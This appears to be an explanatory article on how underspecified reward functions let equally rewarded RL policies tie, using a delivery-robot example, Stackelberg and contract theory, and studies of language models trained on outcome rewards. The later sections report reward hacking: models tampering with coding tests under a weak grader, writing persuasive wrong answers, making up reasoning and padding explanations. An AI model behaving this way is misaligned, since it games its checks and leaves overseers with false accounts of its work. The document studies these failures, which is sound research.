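# How designers should handle ties among equally rewarded policies in reinforcement learning

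## What is a tie between policies, and why should a designer care?

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and gradually shifts toward behaviour that collects more reward. The designer writes the reward function, the rule that assigns these numbers, hoping to produce a particular behaviour.

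A reward function rarely covers everything its designer cares about, so quite different behaviours can earn exactly the same total reward. When behaviours tie in this way, the reward doesn't determine which one training produces. The designer may like one a great deal and dread another, so anyone who writes a reward function has to make an assumption about which of the tied behaviours the agent will end up with.

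Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels from a van to a front door. The reward function gives a reward of 10 for each parcel that a doorstep sensor registers, and 0 for anything else. Three routes of equal length lead to the door. Route A follows the garden path, Route B crosses a flower bed, and Route C breaks through a glass door. All three earn 10 because the sensor registers only the parcel. The designer also cares about damage to the garden and the glass, and so values the routes at 10, 6 and 0.

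### Policies, returns and the optimal set

The usual mathematical model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (where the robot is and whether it still holds the parcel), a set of actions (the moves it can make), the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward function R. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

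A policy, written π, is a rule that tells the agent which action to take in each state, or with what probability to take it. The return of a policy is the total reward that it collects on average. Rewards that arrive later may count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

J(π) = average of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

Here r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the second, and so on. (The discount is why the three routes need the same length. If γ were below 1 and the route through the glass were one step shorter, its reward would arrive sooner and it would win outright.)

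The optimal set, Π(R), contains every policy that reaches the highest possible return under R. A tie occurs when Π(R) has more than one member. If two members behave differently, Π(R) has infinitely many, because an agent can also randomise. For example, a robot that tosses a coin at the van and takes route A on heads and route C on tails also earns 10. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses the general form of this fact. The return is a linear function of how often, after discounting, a policy visits each state and takes each action there, so any weighted average of two optimal patterns of visits is also optimal.

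In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis on agents in very general environments, Leike (2016) says there is an "argmax tie" when two actions both attain the optimal value, and that which one the agent chooses is "irrelevant and can be arbitrary". This is correct for the question Leike was asking, which is how much reward an agent can collect, because both actions yield the same amount.

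### When a tie does harm

The designer's utility, U(π), measures how good the behaviour under policy π is for the designer. It must be defined separately from R, which the agent maximises, even when the designer hopes that the two agree. Wu and colleagues do this by giving the designer and the agent separate reward functions.

If R captured U completely, ties would be harmless, because two policies with equal returns would also be equally good for the designer. Ties can cause harm only when R and U differ, which can happen because R is underspecified or misspecified. The doorstep reward is underspecified because it does not account for flower beds or glass, so it cannot rank policies that differ only in those respects. A misspecified reward ranks such policies incorrectly. For example, if the designer had added a bonus for speed and the way through the glass were the quickest, route C would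 earn strictly more reward than the others, and there would be no tie.

A tie is harmful when policies in the optimal set differ in U, and harmless otherwise. For example, it is harmless if the robot can walk on either the left or the right side of the garden path. A tie is also harmless if two policies differ only in states that neither ever reaches, because they then behave identically. The optimal set of almost any realistic problem contains many policies that differ only in such ways, so the size of the set is a poor measure of the danger, which depends on how much U varies across the set.

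A small change in reward can break an exact tie, but an agent may still treat the policies as tied. Suppose the designer fits a cheap vibration sensor and docks a hundredth of a point for breaking glass. Route C now earns 9.99 and is no longer optimal, but if the robot's estimates of its return are noisy by a tenth of a point, training may never pick up the difference. This is a near-tie: the returns differ by less than the agent or its training can reliably detect. Leike's formal counterpart is the ε-optimal policy, whose value stays within ε of the best possible value after every history. The condition "after every history" matters because, as Leike points out, a policy can be ε-optimal at the start and fail to be so later. A large loss in a rare or distant situation hardly changes the return measured from the first step, so a near-tie at the start can hide a policy that does badly in that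 situation.

### The best, worst and average value of a reward

When policies tie for the highest reward, the reward function does not determine which one the agent will follow, so its worth to the designer is not a single number. Three different numbers are commonly used to measure it.

- The optimistic value is the largest U(π) among the policies in Π(R). It is what the designer gets if the agent happens to take the tied policy that is best for the designer.
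- The pessimistic value is the smallest U(π) among the same policies.
- The average value is the mean of U(π) over the optimal set, with each policy weighted by the probability that the agent takes it. Somebody has to supply those probabilities.

Wu and colleagues define the first two this way, as the maximum and minimum of the designer's payoff over the agent's best responses. Allowing randomised policies changes neither number, because the expected utility of choosing between routes by coin toss lies between their utilities.

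For the doorstep reward, the optimistic value is 10 and the pessimistic value is 0. If the robot takes each of the three routes with equal probability, the average value is (10 + 6 + 0) / 3, or about 5.33.

Now give the designer an alternative. Cameras cover one further route, D, which ends at a parcel locker by the gate. The doorstep sensor never registers a parcel in the locker, so the doorstep reward pays nothing for D. A second reward function could pay 10 when the cameras record the robot taking route D, and nothing otherwise. Route D is then the only optimum. The designer values it at 7, because nothing breaks but the customer has to walk to the gate. (Paying for route A directly would be better still, but no camera covers it.)

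| Reward function | Optimal routes | Optimistic value | Uniform average | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doorstep reward | A, B, C | 10 | 5.33 | 0 |
| Monitored-route reward | D | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A designer who expects the robot to take the best tied route chooses the doorstep reward, which gives 10 rather than 7. A designer who plans for the worst tied route chooses the monitored route, which gives 7 rather than 0. The robot, the garden and the designer's preferences are the same in both cases, so the choice differs only because of the assumption about ties.

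A designer who averages also prefers the monitored route here, but only because of the weights. Suppose routes A and B are equally likely and route C has probability q. The doorstep reward is then worth 8(1 − q) on average, which exceeds 7 when q is below one eighth. So if broken glass is rare enough, the designer who averages prefers the doorstep reward, while its pessimistic value stays at 0 as long as route C is optimal. Equal weights aren't neutral either, because they depend on how the designer counts routes. If route C is split into "through the left pane" and "through the right pane", the uniform average over the four listed routes falls from 5.33 to 4, even though the robot can do exactly the same things as before. An average is therefore about as trustworthy as the probabilities used to compute it, which have to come from some knowledge of how training picks among tied policies.

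### Strong and weak equilibria

Game theorists faced the same difficulty long before anyone trained robots this way. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower observes it and responds with whatever is best for itself. According to Caruso, Ceparano and Morgan (2022), in *On construction of subgame perfect Nash equilibria in Stackelberg games*, von Stackelberg originally studied a market in which two firms moved in sequence and the follower had exactly one best reply to anything the leader did. This rules out ties, so the leader can predict the follower's reply.

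Leitmann's *On generalized Stackelberg strategies* (1978) instead allowed the follower several equally rational replies. Its generalised strategy guarantees that the leader's cost stays within a known bound, whichever rational reply the follower chooses. This is effectively worst-case planning. Wu and colleagues credit Alj, Breton and Haurie's *Sequential Stackelberg equilibria in two-person games* (1988) with the terms now in use, "strong" and "weak" Stackelberg equilibrium. The leader plays optimally in both, but assumes that the follower will break ties in the leader's favour in the strong equilibrium and against the leader in the weak one. Caruso and colleagues also describe an "intermediate" problem, in which the leader assigns probabilities to all the follower's optimal replies. The average value derives from this problem.

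*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies this to reinforcement learning by treating the reward function as the designer's commitment and the agent's optimal policy as the follower's best response. The strong convention then corresponds to the optimistic value and the weak convention to the pessimistic one. The weak convention does not assume that the agent is hostile, or that a robot trained on the doorstep reward wants to break glass. It takes the minimum over the tied policies to compute what the designer can count on.

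The leader's own optimisation tends to produce exact ties, so a designer can't dismiss them as rare accidents. Consider a small game from Garrido-Merchán. The leader plays its first action with probability p and its second action otherwise. The follower earns p from its first reply and 1 − p from its second, so it prefers the second reply when p is below one half. The leader earns 3 + p if the follower gives the second reply and only 1 + p if it gives the first. The leader therefore wants p as high as possible without losing the second reply, so it chooses p = 0.5, where the follower is indifferent. Under the strong convention, the follower gives the second reply and the leader earns 3.5. If the follower gives the first reply instead, the leader earns 1.5.

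Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, show that this is typical of a large class of games. They call a strong equilibrium unstable if it has a harmful tie, meaning that the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. If the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader has a unique best commitment, and if that commitment involves randomising, the equilibrium is unstable.

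The theorem does not carry over directly to a designer who writes a reward function, because that designer is not mixing actions, but the mechanism behind it can. Wu and colleagues construct a grid world in which the designer gains 1 if the agent passes through a particular square, and may add at most one unit of reward there. The agent already has a route worth 3 that avoids the square, while the route through it is worth 2 plus whatever the designer adds. Adding the full unit makes the two routes tie, and the designer cannot add more to make the agent prefer the route through the square. This reward has an optimistic value of 1 and a pessimistic value of 0, and no other permitted reward has a pessimistic value above 0.

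The leader can avoid the tie by moving slightly away from it, but this is reliable only if the follower never makes mistakes. In Garrido-Merchán's game, the leader can play p = 0.49, which makes the second reply the follower's only best response and still earns the leader 3.49. But the follower's rewards for the two replies then differ by only 0.02. A follower that cannot detect so small a difference may choose the first reply, which leaves the leader with 1.49. Bulinski and colleagues warn that near an unstable optimum, a follower who makes a small sacrifice, perhaps inadvertently, can greatly reduce the leader's reward. This makes exact ties and near-ties hard to treat separately in practice.

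Backing further away from a tie gives up more value, and sometimes this loss is larger than the loss from the tie itself. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023), which studies followers that may give any reply within some tolerance δ of the best one, gives an example with two replies. With illustrative numbers, the leader has an action that earns it 10 or 9, depending on the reply, and the follower is indifferent between the two. The leader can make the follower prefer the better reply only by mixing in a second action that earns the leader nothing. If the follower's tolerance is 2, the leader has to play that second action at least a fifth of the time to rule out the worse reply, which leaves it with 8 at most. Even a leader who expects the worst should then keep the tie, because it guarantees 9. The robot's designer would be in the same position if there were no glass door and the flower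 bed were a cheap one, so that route B was worth 8. The doorstep reward would still have a harmful tie, but it would guarantee 8, while the monitored route guarantees 7.

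## How does an underspecified reward create ties?

A reward function reduces everything that happens in an episode (one run of the task) to a single number, and any difference that leaves the number unchanged can produce a tie. Rewards leave differences out because sensors cost money, some qualities are hard to measure, and designers overlook some differences. These omissions take a few common forms, some much more harmful than others.

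### Where ties come from

The simplest form is a side effect that the reward leaves out, such as the glass that the delivery robot breaks on route C. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the similar example of a robot that knocks over a vase. Such omissions don't always create ties. The paper also mentions people who cut down a rainforest and unintentionally harm its animals. The loggers profit from cutting down the trees, so they aren't indifferent between doing so and leaving the forest alone. Leaving the animals out of the objective creates a tie only where sparing them wouldn't reduce the loggers' profit.

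A reward can also depend only on the outcome and not on how the agent produced it, so every way of reaching the same outcome ties. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, call such rewards "consequentialist". A teacher who marks only the final answer, for example, gives the same mark to a pupil who worked it out and a pupil who copied it. Whether these ties do harm depends on what counts as the outcome. In the paper's model, the designer's own preferences also depend only on outcomes, so two policies that lead to the same outcomes are equally good, and a fixed numbering of the policies can settle which one the agent takes. The delivery robot's owner, by contrast, counts a broken door as part of the outcome, but the doorstep sensor doesn't register it, so the robot gets the same reward whether or not it breaks the door.

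Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, gives a small example of this. A cleaning robot on a five-by-five grid can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and the reward counts the cells that a sensor does not read as dirty. Over 20 random layouts, a hand-written policy that hides dirt finished with an average sensor score of 24.0 and disposed of none of the dirt. A policy that carries dirt to the bin finished with an average score of 23.9 and disposed of an average of 3.6 of the 4 patches.

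This is a near-tie on the final score, but Osei trained the agent with a reward for each increase in the score and a discount factor of 0.95. Hiding a patch of dirt takes one action, while a trip to the bin takes several, so a robot that uses the bin reaches its next patch later and earns less for it. The discount therefore turns the near-tie into a preference for hiding. The trained agent covered two patches and took none to the bin.

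Other rewards measure the right thing and then throw detail away by capping it. A warehouse robot that earns 1 for sorting at least 90 parcels an hour gets the same for 90 as for 120. Binary rewards take this to the limit, and they are common in training language models on problems with checkable answers. *F-GRPO* (2026), a paper on such training, gives the usual rule for a response:

R = R_w + (R_c − R_w) · 1[correct]

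Here 1[correct] equals 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it is not. R_c is typically 1, and R_w is 0 or −1. Because all correct responses earn R_c and all incorrect ones earn R_w, a tidy program ties with an unreadable one if both pass all the tests, and a nearly correct response ties with a nonsensical one.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) uses the term "simplification" for replacing strict preferences between policies with equalities, and shows that a designer can't always choose which preferences to give up. In one small environment with four policies, any reward that gives three of them equal value gives the fourth the same value. So a designer who wanted to treat three acceptable policies as equal could accidentally make an unacceptable fourth policy optimal.

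Symmetry also produces ties, which are usually harmless. If a robot has to cross an empty five-by-five grid from one corner to the opposite one, 70 shortest routes tie, and the designer has no reason to prefer any of them. Symmetry causes trouble when the designer does prefer one of the tied policies. A simulated car on an empty road may earn the same reward for keeping left as for keeping right, but the designer wants it to keep to the legal side. This tie is also due to an omission, because the reward leaves out the rule of the road.

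### Underspecified or misspecified?

Both faults can produce the same bad behaviour. Suppose a designer wants a model to answer medical questions correctly and cite the relevant studies. An answer-only reward gives 1 point for a correct answer. A citation reward gives the same point plus 0.1 for each study cited. A careful response cites the two relevant studies, while a padded response gives the same answer with ten citations, eight of them irrelevant.

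| Reward | Careful response | Padded response |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Citation | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The answer-only reward is underspecified. If these are the only two responses available, its optimistic value is the worth of the careful response and its pessimistic value is the worth of the padded one, so the designer's assumption about ties matters. The citation reward is misspecified, and all three of its values equal the worth of the padded response whatever the designer assumes about ties.

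The answer-only reward also needs a smaller repair, because any positive bonus for relevance makes the careful response strictly best. Under the citation reward, the bonus has to exceed a gap of 0.8.

A single reward can be underspecified for one comparison and misspecified for another. *FaithRL* (2026), which proposes a method for training models to reason soundly, points out that rewards for the final answer reinforce wrong steps that happen to lead to the right answer and penalise valid partial derivations. A lucky derivation ties with a sound one that also ends correctly, but it earns strictly more than a derivation that is sound until a slip in the last line. A designer who cares about reasoning would prefer the derivation with the slip to the lucky one.

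However, two responses can earn the same reward even when the policies that produced them earn different rewards on average. On a question with four options, a lucky guess gets full marks, but a model that always guesses earns 0.25 on average, less than one that solves the question. For the policies to tie, the shortcut has to work as often as the real method.

### Are exact ties a mathematical accident?

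There is a mathematical argument that exact ties almost never happen. The return of a policy is J(π) = f · r, where r lists the reward in each state and f lists how often the policy visits each state, after discounting. Two policies with visit lists f and f′ tie only if (f − f′) · r = 0. If the lists differ, the rewards that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane, which has no volume, just as a line across a square has no area.

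*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves that when a reward is drawn from a continuous distribution, two distinct lists tie with probability zero. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends this result to show that, for any discount factor between 0 and 1, almost every reward function has exactly one optimal pattern of visits from each state. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) varies the environment instead of the reward and similarly concludes that the optimal policy is unique in all environments except a set of measure zero.

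These results don't help much in practice, because designers choose rewards like 0, 1 and occasionally 10 rather than drawing them from a continuous distribution. Suppose three routes end in three different places, and a separate fair coin flip sets the reward at each place to 0 or 1. Two or more routes share the highest reward in five of the eight possible cases. If each reward were instead a random real number between 0 and 1, the probability of a tie would be zero.

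Designers also build most rewards from a few measured quantities, called features. The reward is then a weighted sum, and so is the return:

J(π) = w₁μ₁(π) + w₂μ₂(π) + … + w_kμ_k(π)

Each w is a weight the designer chooses, and each μ is the policy's average discounted total of one feature. If two policies have the same feature totals, they tie under every setting of the weights, including weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution. The delivery robot's features might be a parcel count and a step count. Routes A, B and C each register one parcel in the same number of steps, so no weighting of parcels against steps can separate them. To do that, the designer needs a new feature, such as a vibration sensor's reading.

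This is consistent with the lemma in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which requires the two lists to differ. The routes visit different states, but a reward built from these two features depends only on the feature totals, which are identical. The argument in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* has a similar gap. It relies on a certain kind of smooth function being zero either almost nowhere or everywhere, and if the reward is the same in every state, the difference between two policies is zero everywhere.

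Near-ties are common even with continuous rewards. If the returns of two policies are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, they differ by less than 0.05 about one time in ten.

The objection is partly right for rewards that a neural network learns from human ratings. The network scores texts so finely that two different texts seldom tie exactly. But small differences between scores may reflect quirks of the network rather than what the designer wants, so the designer faces near-ties and small misspecifications instead of exact ties.

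### The reward that makes every policy optimal

The extreme case comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would make observed behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward of zero everywhere always fits. Every policy then earns 0, so every policy is optimal, including the one the researcher observed.

Any other constant reward also makes every policy tie if the task never ends. With a reward of c at every step, every policy earns c/(1 − γ). *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* notes that every pattern of visits is optimal for a constant reward function. If the agent can end the episode, a positive constant breaks the tie by giving it a reason to keep going, but the all-zero reward still leaves every policy tied. Showing that the intended behaviour is optimal under a reward function is therefore a very weak argument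 for using that function, and the designer also has to check which other behaviours are optimal under it.

A designer who knows exactly what the agent should do can, in principle, avoid ties unless the desired behaviour is randomised. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* proves that any policy, in any environment, is optimal under some reward function, and that for any deterministic policy (one that never randomises), some reward function makes it the only optimal policy. But suppose a security robot should choose between two patrol routes by coin toss, so that burglars can't predict its route. Any reward that makes the coin toss optimal also makes it optimal to take the same route every night.

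### Language models rewarded only for the answer

Much of the current evidence on underspecified rewards comes from language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes outcome rewards, process rewards and hybrids of the two. An outcome reward is 1 if a verifier, usually a program, accepts the final answer, and 0 otherwise. A process reward adds up scores for the intermediate steps. Outcome rewards are easy to compute where a verifier exists, but they don't score the reasoning.

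*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) treats several failures of such models as one phenomenon, the "clever slacker". A clever slacker answers correctly but ignores the user's other instructions, or reaches the answer by a shortcut and makes up the reasoning. The paper writes the true reward as the training reward plus a missing reward. A policy that is optimal for the training reward is strictly suboptimal for the true reward if, in some state it reaches, another action is also optimal under the training reward and switching to it would gain something under the missing reward. The proof compares the two options in that state. Their training values are equal, so the difference in their true values comes entirely from the missing reward.

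This shows that a slacker can be optimal for the training reward, but not that training will produce one. Xu describes the model as taking "the path of least resistance", but the training reward doesn't include effort, and a diligent policy may be just as optimal. The proposition also covers only ties, because it requires the better action to be optimal under the training reward. Some of the experiments Xu uses it to explain probably don't meet that condition.

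The evidence on lost instruction-following comes from Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, who built a benchmark of maths problems with instructions attached. They compared base models from the Qwen family before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Xu reproduces the results, which are averages over five sets of maths problems, in percent:

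| Model | Responses that obey every instruction | Average share of instructions obeyed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.00 → 9.52 | 27.26 → 23.97 | 1.21 → 14.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.95 → 10.48 | 33.13 → 27.26 | 13.59 → 28.39 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.28 → 8.33 | 23.33 → 21.31 | 18.91 → 24.88 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.76 → 7.85 | 23.53 → 22.62 | 20.68 → 32.61 |

Obedience falls in every row, but only Qwen2.5-7B shows a large drop in the share of responses that obey every instruction. If obedience didn't affect accuracy, obedient and disobedient policies would tie, and we might expect a modest drift. But Fu and colleagues found that simple interventions which recovered some obedience also reduced reasoning performance. Where obedience lowers accuracy, disobedient policies get strictly more reward, and the reward is misspecified. This may well be true of an instruction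 to be brief, since a model may need the space to reason, whereas an instruction to end with a particular phrase looks more like a true tie.

Models also often fail to follow instructions about the reasoning itself. *ReasonIF* (2025), a benchmark that tests instructions on, for example, the language and length of the reasoning, found that even the best open model tested complied in fewer than 25% of its reasoning traces. An outcome reward doesn't score these traces, so a policy that ignores the instructions can earn as much as one that follows them. The result is consistent with such a tie, but testing finished models can't show how much of the failure the reward caused.

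Cheating on programming tests is harder to describe as a tie. In an experiment that Xu reviews, OpenAI's o3-mini models trained on coding tasks with a weak grader that checked only whether the tests passed. The models learned to tamper with the tests, and cheating attempts rose to nearly 80%. A strong grader that penalised tampering prevented this. Under the weak grader, honest work ties with tampering only on problems that the model can solve. On other problems, tampering earns full marks and honest work earns nothing, so the grader is misspecified.

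Xu also discusses a model trained on human feedback. Its performance rose by 9.4 points according to human evaluators, but its true performance fell by 1.8. The model had learned to write persuasive wrong answers. This is a clear case of misspecification, because training rewarded persuasion more than accuracy.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) offers better evidence of a true tie. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 reasoning tasks, rewarding only the answer, and measured two properties of the written reasoning.

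- To measure causal importance, they cut the reasoning short at each point, made the model answer at once, and compared its confidence in its final answer with its confidence after the full reasoning. A score near 0 means that the model had effectively settled on the answer before it started to reason.
- To measure sufficiency, they removed the answer from the reasoning and asked another model to work it out, once with the original question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if both attempts give the same answer.

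Causal importance fell during training in 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell in 17. Yu and colleagues then trained models to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these models were about as accurate as the ones that reasoned (0.053 better on average, on a scale from 0 to 1). On the other tasks, reasoning improved accuracy by 0.18. So where both measures were low, the model could write almost any reasoning without losing reward. When the researchers added a reward for causal importance or sufficiency, the reasoning improved and accuracy stayed about the same, so good and bad reasoning had earned roughly equal outcome rewards.

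But these policies did not always tie for the highest reward. On eight tasks where both measures were close to zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the model on reasoning written by a stronger model. With enough examples, final accuracy reached roughly 0.5 to 0.63, compared with about 0.3 without them. The more accurate policies earn a higher outcome reward, so the original training had stopped well short of the optimal set. Some bad reasoning therefore reflects incomplete training rather than a tie among optimal policies.

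*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared underspecified and misspecified rewards on a single task. The model reads a request to use a computer system, decides whether the access rules allow it, and names the features of the request that determine the decision. The rules are short programs and only 124,416 requests are possible, so the researchers could compute exactly which features matter and give each explanation a true score. Before any training, they measured how often each candidate reward ranked the worse of two explanations higher, counting a tie as half an error. A reward based only on the decision had an error of 0.504, no better than chance.

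They then trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 150 steps, starting from a true score of 0.731. An exact reward for the explanation raised this to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. The decision-only reward left it at 0.714, within the margin of error of the starting point. The model almost always made the right decision, so nearly every attempt earned full marks. The training method compares several attempts at the same request and has no signal to use when they all score the same, which happened in 137 of the 150 steps. For this model, the decision-only reward was effectively constant and gave about as little training signal as the all-zero reward would have.

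Arunkumar and colleagues also tried a sufficiency reward, which checks whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision. The true score fell to 0.667 and 0.639 in two runs, and the model padded its explanations, citing about eight features instead of the previous five or six. In theory, a minimal explanation and one that cites every feature tie for the highest reward, because both are sufficient. But a model that is unsure which features matter can lose reward by omitting one, not by adding one. Padding therefore earns more on average, so the reward is misspecified for an agent that makes mistakes.

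The decision-only reward did less damage in this comparison, but that result comes from a single run. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software, one decision-only run finished 0.094 below the run with the exact reward, and a sufficiency run finished 0.093 below it. The decision-only run was still earning almost full reward, so a designer who watched only the reward would not have noticed the shortfall.

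## What follows if the designer assumes the best tied policy?

A designer who expects the best tied policy ranks reward functions by their optimistic value. In symbols, the designer solves

maximise U(π) over all R in 𝓡 and all π in Π(R)

Here 𝓡 is the set of reward functions the designer can use, and Π(R) is the set of optimal policies under R. The designer chooses the reward and the policy together, as though the agent would follow whichever optimal policy the designer named. For the delivery robot, the solution is the doorstep reward paired with route A.

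This formula credits a reward function for the good policies it makes optimal and doesn't penalize it for the bad ones. If 𝓡 includes the all-zero reward, under which every policy is optimal, the designer can pair that reward with the best policy in the environment, and no other reward can score higher. The optimistic assumption can therefore recommend a reward that teaches the agent nothing. An agent trained from scratch has no preferences of its own, so the problem is more severe here than in economics, where an employee or a rival firm still prefers some actions to others when the leader pays nothing.

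### Why optimism is the usual convention

Contract theory studies a principal who can't observe an agent's actions and so pays the agent according to outcomes. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes breaking ties in the principal's favour as standard. Much of the reason is mathematical convenience.

One convenience is that a best choice of reward function exists. *Designing Exploration Contracts* (2024) describes favourable tie-breaking as the assumption that makes the maximisation well defined, and *Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker--Defender Attrition Game* (2025) gives a short argument for this that carries over to rewards. Suppose 𝓡 is closed and bounded, and there are finitely many deterministic policies. Then some sequence of reward functions in 𝓡 converges to a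 reward R in 𝓡 while its optimistic values approach the highest possible level. One deterministic policy must be the designer's favourite optimal policy infinitely often along the sequence. Each time, it earns at least as much as every other policy. This inequality still holds in the limit, so the policy is also optimal under R, and R attains the highest value.

According to *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (Pujara and Sinha, 2025), the usual existence theorem for the pessimistic problem also requires the follower's set of optimal replies to be lower semicontinuous. Roughly, every reply that is optimal at one commitment must be close to an optimal reply at each nearby commitment. A tie that disappears when the leader changes its commitment slightly violates this condition.

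Assuming the best tied policy also simplifies the design problem. The designer and the imagined tie-breaker both maximise U, so their two problems merge into one. The designer can take each policy in turn and look for a reward in 𝓡 that makes it optimal. The optimality conditions, J(π) ≥ J(π′) for every rival π′, are linear in the reward. Contract theorists similarly solve one linear program per action, a method that Dütting and colleagues trace to Grossman and Hart in 1983. Under pessimism, the designer must also find the worst optimal reply to each candidate reward, which Pujara and Sinha describe as effectively adding a third level to the problem.

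In reinforcement learning, the merged problem can still be hard because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. In *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024) study a principal who adds bonuses to an agent's existing reward within a budget. They show that finding the best bonuses is NP-hard even when the agent breaks ties in the principal's favor, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

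The linear programs also tend to produce ties. In an example from Dütting and colleagues, an agent can do nothing, exert moderate effort at a cost of 1, or exert large effort at a cost of 2. Doing nothing brings the principal nothing. Moderate effort brings 1 or 7 with equal probability, and large effort brings 7 with probability 5/6 and 1 otherwise. The optimal contract pays the agent 3 when the outcome is 7 and nothing otherwise. Moderate effort then earns the agent 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and large effort earns it 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. The principal keeps 3.5 on average under large effort and 2.5 under moderate effort. The tie arises because the program minimizes the expected payment under which large effort is optimal, which lowers the payment until another action is just as attractive to the agent.

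### A commitment worth 3.5 or 1.5

The small game from Garrido-Merchán shows how much can depend on such a tie. These are its full payoffs, with the leader's first in each cell:

| | Follower's first reply | Follower's second reply |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's first action | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader's second action | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both players move at the same time, the leader does better with its first action whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out and chooses the first reply, so the leader earns 2.

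If the leader can instead commit to playing its first action with probability p, it earns 3 + p when p is below 1/2 and 1 + p when p is above 1/2. Its payoff rises towards 3.5 as p approaches 1/2, then drops to just above 1.5 once p passes it. Under the optimistic convention, the leader earns 3.5 at the tie, where p = 1/2.

Committing then appears to earn the leader 1.5 more than moving simultaneously. But if the follower gives the other reply at the tie, the leader earns 1.5, less than the 2 it would have earned without committing. The leader can secure almost 3.5 by stopping just short of 1/2, but no commitment below 1/2 is the best one, because the leader can always earn slightly more by moving closer.

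In *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, Conitzer (2016) analyses the same game with 1 subtracted from each of the leader's payoffs. He observes that if the follower gives the favourable reply at the tie, committing to 1/2 is optimal, and that this is the game's only subgame perfect equilibrium (a pair of plans in which each player does the best it can at every point where it might have to move). With any other reply at the tie, the leader would have no best commitment, so there would be no equilibrium. This is a reason for a theorist to assume the favourable reply, but it doesn't give the follower a reason to choose it, since the follower earns 1/2 either way. Nothing in an agent's training depends on whether its designer's problem has an exact maximum.

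A better argument for optimism is that it usually gives a correct estimate of the value the leader can achieve. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs form an interval. In generic games, which have no special coincidences among the payoffs, this interval shrinks to a single number. Bulinski and colleagues explain that in almost all games the leader can get as close as it likes to the optimistic value even if every tie goes against it, though it may need a slightly different commitment. So 3.5 is a fair estimate of what the leader can get in Garrido-Merchán's game, but p = 1/2 is still a poor choice for achieving it.

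But a designer can't always assume the generic case, because rewards built from a few features contain the coincidences it excludes.

Optimism can also be harmless in contracts that guard against unknown actions. *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (Peng and Tang, 2024) considers a principal who knows only some of the agent's possible actions and randomises over contracts that pay the agent a share of the output. The best guaranteed payoff is the same under favourable and unfavourable tie-breaking unless the optimal contract pays nothing. With no pay, the agent is indifferent among actions that cost it nothing, including idleness, and the principal has to assume that the agent chooses to work. This is a milder version of the problem with an all-zero reward, which ties every policy.

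### The small-payment defence

The usual defence of optimism is that the leader could always pay a little extra to get the reply it wants. Dütting and colleagues make this argument, and it works in their example. If the principal pays 3.03 for the best outcome instead of 3, the agent earns 0.525 from the large effort and 0.515 from the moderate effort, so it strictly prefers the large effort. The principal then keeps 3.475 instead of 3.5.

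An agent that makes a sequence of decisions needs a bonus at more than one of them. Ben-Porat and colleagues assume that the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour, concede that this is "with loss of generality", and offer a lemma to remedy it. Suppose several policies tie under the agent's combined reward, one of them, π*, is strictly better for the principal than the others, and the environment is acyclic, so the agent never returns to a state it has left. Then for any small ε > 0, the principal can make π* the agent's only optimal policy by raising the total bonus by ε.

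The extra bonus for an action in state s is

2^d(s) · δ if π* takes that action in s, and 0 otherwise

where δ is a tiny positive amount. Ben-Porat and colleagues call d(s) the depth of the state. For their proof to work, depth has to be counted from the end, as the largest number of decisions that can still follow s. The last decision then carries a bonus of δ, the one before it 2δ, the one before that 4δ, and so on.

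Suppose a rival policy first departs from π* in a state with depth d. It forfeits a bonus of 2^d · δ there. Even if it copies π* at every later decision, it can collect at most

(1 + 2 + … + 2^(d−1)) · δ = (2^d − 1) · δ

which is less than it gave up. Since π* was already optimal before the extra bonus, the rival has no other advantage to make up the difference. The doubling is needed because a detour may be longer than the intended route. A flat bonus would pay the agent for each additional decision, and could make the detour more attractive.

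In the lemma, cost is the sum of the bonuses over all states and actions. This equals δ times the sum of 2^d(s) over the states, so the principal can choose δ to make the cost equal ε.

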